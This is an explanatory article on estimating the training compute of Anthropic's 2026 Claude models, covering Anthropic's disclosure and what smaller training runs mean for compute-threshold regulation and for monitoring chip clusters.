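Memory limits the total number of parameters, including the idle ones. Anthropic can serve Opus on Amazon's Trainium2 Ultra systems, each of which has 64 chips and a total of 6 terabytes of fast memory. Nesov assumed that the parameters take up half of this memory, at one byte each, and that users' conversations take up the rest, which leaves room for 3 trillion parameters. Splitting a larger model over several systems would make it generate text more slowly.

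Finally, Nesov checked whether Anthropic's prices made sense for a model of this size. Reading a million tokens takes 2 × 650 billion × 1 million = 1.3 × 10^18 operations. At 60% utilization, that occupies one Trainium2 chip for 0.46 hours and costs about $0.57. Writing a million tokens costs about $9, because the chips must repeatedly fetch the parameters and a record of the conversation from memory. Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens for reading and $25 for writing. Customers mostly pay for reading, and they get a 90% discount on text that the system has recently processed. Nesov calculated a gross margin of 83% to 84% for typical usage, which agreed with SemiAnalysis's claim that it was above 80%.

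However, prices are ambiguous evidence of a model's size. One reader objected that Opus 4.5 was probably much smaller than Opus 4.0, because it cost a third as much and ran faster. Nesov replied that Anthropic didn't have enough Trainium2 Ultra systems when it released Opus 4.0, which would have made the same model slow and expensive to serve.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining results and disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, counting both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Many were well below that figure, and some of the models under it advanced the frontier. Kaplan's fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote the same day that people had often overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

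"Most" refers to the number of models, including small ones such as Haiku, so all of Anthropic's largest models could be above 10^26. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov thought that Mythos and Fable might be above it, and probably Opus 5.5 too, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below it and Opus 5.0 was possibly below it. The disclosure also leaves out models that Anthropic hasn't released. 机器之心 reports three of these, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best released model.

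The count is also less clear if several models share their pretraining. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 had the same pretraining loss (a measure of error in predicting text), which suggests but doesn't prove that Anthropic built both on one pretrained model. Depending on the counting rule, the total for each later release could include all the compute used for the shared pretraining or only the compute for what Anthropic added.

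Some outside estimates had been more accurate. In September 2025, Epoch AI noted that most of the best models since GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, those models each took less than 6 × 10^25. The disclosure suggests that the pattern continued at Anthropic for most of 2026.

### Nesov's revision

If Opus 4.x was among the models below 10^26, Nesov's estimate was at least three times too high. The day after the disclosure, Nesov replied to backslashN with a new guess. The token counts and the revised number of operations in the table follow from Nesov's other figures.

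| | First estimate | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100s' worth) | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Utilization when serving users | 60% to 70% | about 40% |
| Operations | 3 × 10^26 | about 7.5 × 10^25 |

Half as many chips at half the speed perform a quarter of the operations in the same time. Halving the number of chips makes the run cheaper, but the change of number format would not have saved Anthropic any money, because it only reduced the number of operations each chip did in that time.

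The disclosure shows that at least one of the first set of assumptions was wrong, but not which. Anthropic could have used all 50,000 H100s in 16-bit and stopped after six weeks, or trained the 650-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. Either assumption gives about 7.8 × 10^25 operations. The limit applies to the product of these numbers, so one of them can be too high or too low if another offsets it. The total of 3 trillion parameters doesn't enter the calculation, so it remains as uncertain as before.

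The check against Anthropic's prices gave false reassurance because it could not have revealed the error. The cost of reading a token is proportional to active parameters divided by utilization, and Nesov reduced both by about a third, so the estimated cost barely changed, from $0.57 per million tokens read for the larger model to about $0.59 for the smaller one. An outsider would need the utilization of Anthropic's servers to infer a model's size from its price, and Anthropic doesn't publish that either.

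Nesov also cut the estimate from 6 × 10^27 operations to about 1.5 × 10^27 for Anthropic's next model, whose pretraining the company has postponed to January 2027. This assumes that the error was about as big for the largest models as for Opus. Anthropic's statement can't be used to test this assumption, because it may not cover the largest models.

### The limit compared with Anthropic's fleet

A run of 10^26 operations is less than 3% of what Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done in 90 days. But some of the models released in 2026 may be based on pretraining done much earlier, when the company had fewer chips. The table assumes that the fleet grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on computing did.

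| Date of the run | H100-equivalents | Most the fleet could do in 90 days | 10^26 as a share of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 300,000 | 9 × 10^26 | 11% |
| Mid-2025 | 600,000 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 5% |
| End of 2025 | 1.19 million | 3.7 × 10^27 | 3% |
| Mid-2026 | 2.4 million | 7.4 × 10^27 | 1% |

If Nesov is right that Anthropic pretrained Opus 4 in late 2024 and based later versions on it, that run could have used up to about a tenth of the fleet's capacity. The share would be nearer 7% if the fleet grew only 2.7-fold in 2025, as Anthropic's spending did. For a model pretrained in the spring of 2026, the share would be 1% or 2%. Allowing for when the model was pretrained narrows the gap between the fleet and the run, but the fleet's capacity is still at least nine times what the run used.

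The difference in spending is just as large. According to You, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023, enough for three runs of 10^26 operations at about $139 million each. It spent more than 20 times that annual total in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic needs it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, even though no single run accounts for most of the total.

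### Missing figures

Anthropic has published an upper limit, which is more information than most developers have given. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public record for 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026, counting both estimates and disclosures.

| | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 27 | 35 |
| With a figure for training compute | 8 | 35 |
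| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

Training compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system in the sample from 2026. The sample is not a complete list of models, so the proportions may differ across the industry. The gaps are still a serious problem for anyone relating compute to capability, because open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have compute figures but no time horizons, while most closed models have time horizons but no compute figures.

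Costa warns against treating the gaps as random, because whether a figure exists depends on the developer and the date. A trend fitted to models with known compute mostly describes open-weight models and older closed ones. Anthropic's disclosure shows how such a trend could mislead. If the missing models were typically smaller than people assumed, the trend for leading models was flatter than it looked, though a few very large runs could also be missing.

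Developers keep run sizes secret mainly for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure had some downside for Anthropic but thought the subject had become too important for secrecy, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic was more guarded with METR's report, from which it redacted information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies could publish the compute for each model immediately, since they already know it. Those figures would resolve much of the uncertainty left by Anthropic's statement that most of its Claude models this year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs.

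Anthropic and OpenAI have now published pretraining losses, but these are a poor guide to the size of a run. OpenAI released figures for 13 models, tested on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as in the preceding years. Larger runs or better methods could explain this. gw thinks both happened together, as OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of research and started using its idle capacity.

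The loss of Anthropic's models also fell faster in 2026, although most of their training runs stayed below 10^26 operations. Opus 5.5 had a loss of 0.243, lower than the 0.248 of Fable 5.1, a model from a larger class released only a month earlier. An analyst who assumed that a lower loss meant a larger run would have concluded that Opus 5.5 had the larger run, but Opus 5.5 may simply have had better training methods.

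### What smaller runs mean for regulation

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models count as frontier models. Nesov's first estimate put Opus 4.x well above that threshold, and the revised estimate puts it below. Regulators who relied on public estimates could be wrong about which models the laws cover, and they would need the developers' figures to check.

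McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models, and said it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic supported 10^26 as a starting point when it backed SB 53, but since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The proposal is more credible because it would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the rules.

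A lower threshold may help only for a while. Kaplan thinks that as research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 in a little over two years. At the faster rate of sixfold a year, that tenfold reduction would happen in less than 16 months.

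The same problem affects proposed international agreements to monitor large groups of chips. The commenter backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for these proposals. One of them, Plan A, would have developers publish their improved methods, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

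Nesov answered that the danger depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a secret project would still need 10^26 to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. Running 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilization takes about 32,000 H100s and 44 megawatts. That is a large building, but sites under 100 megawatts are the easiest for outside trackers to miss. After another threefold efficiency gain, 11,000 chips would be enough. Monitoring could still work for now, but inspectors would have to look for smaller sites every year.

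OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. A limit on training compute could have the same flaw, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks and probably took fewer operations to train. Kaplan also warns that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no commercial harm, or turn to heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be less safe. He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of finished models and measures of how much AI is speeding up research, according to 机器之心.

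Another option is to regulate a developer's research computing as a whole. Tadepalli favors this because research computing seems to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a developer uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. Under a limit on research computing, it would shift most of that 64% to serving customers and safety work.

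Such a rule would cover a developer that makes most of its progress through many small runs, which a threshold for single runs would miss. It would also be harder to enforce. An auditor can calculate the number of operations in a run from its chips and duration, but has to judge whether an experiment is capabilities or safety research, and the same experiment can be both.
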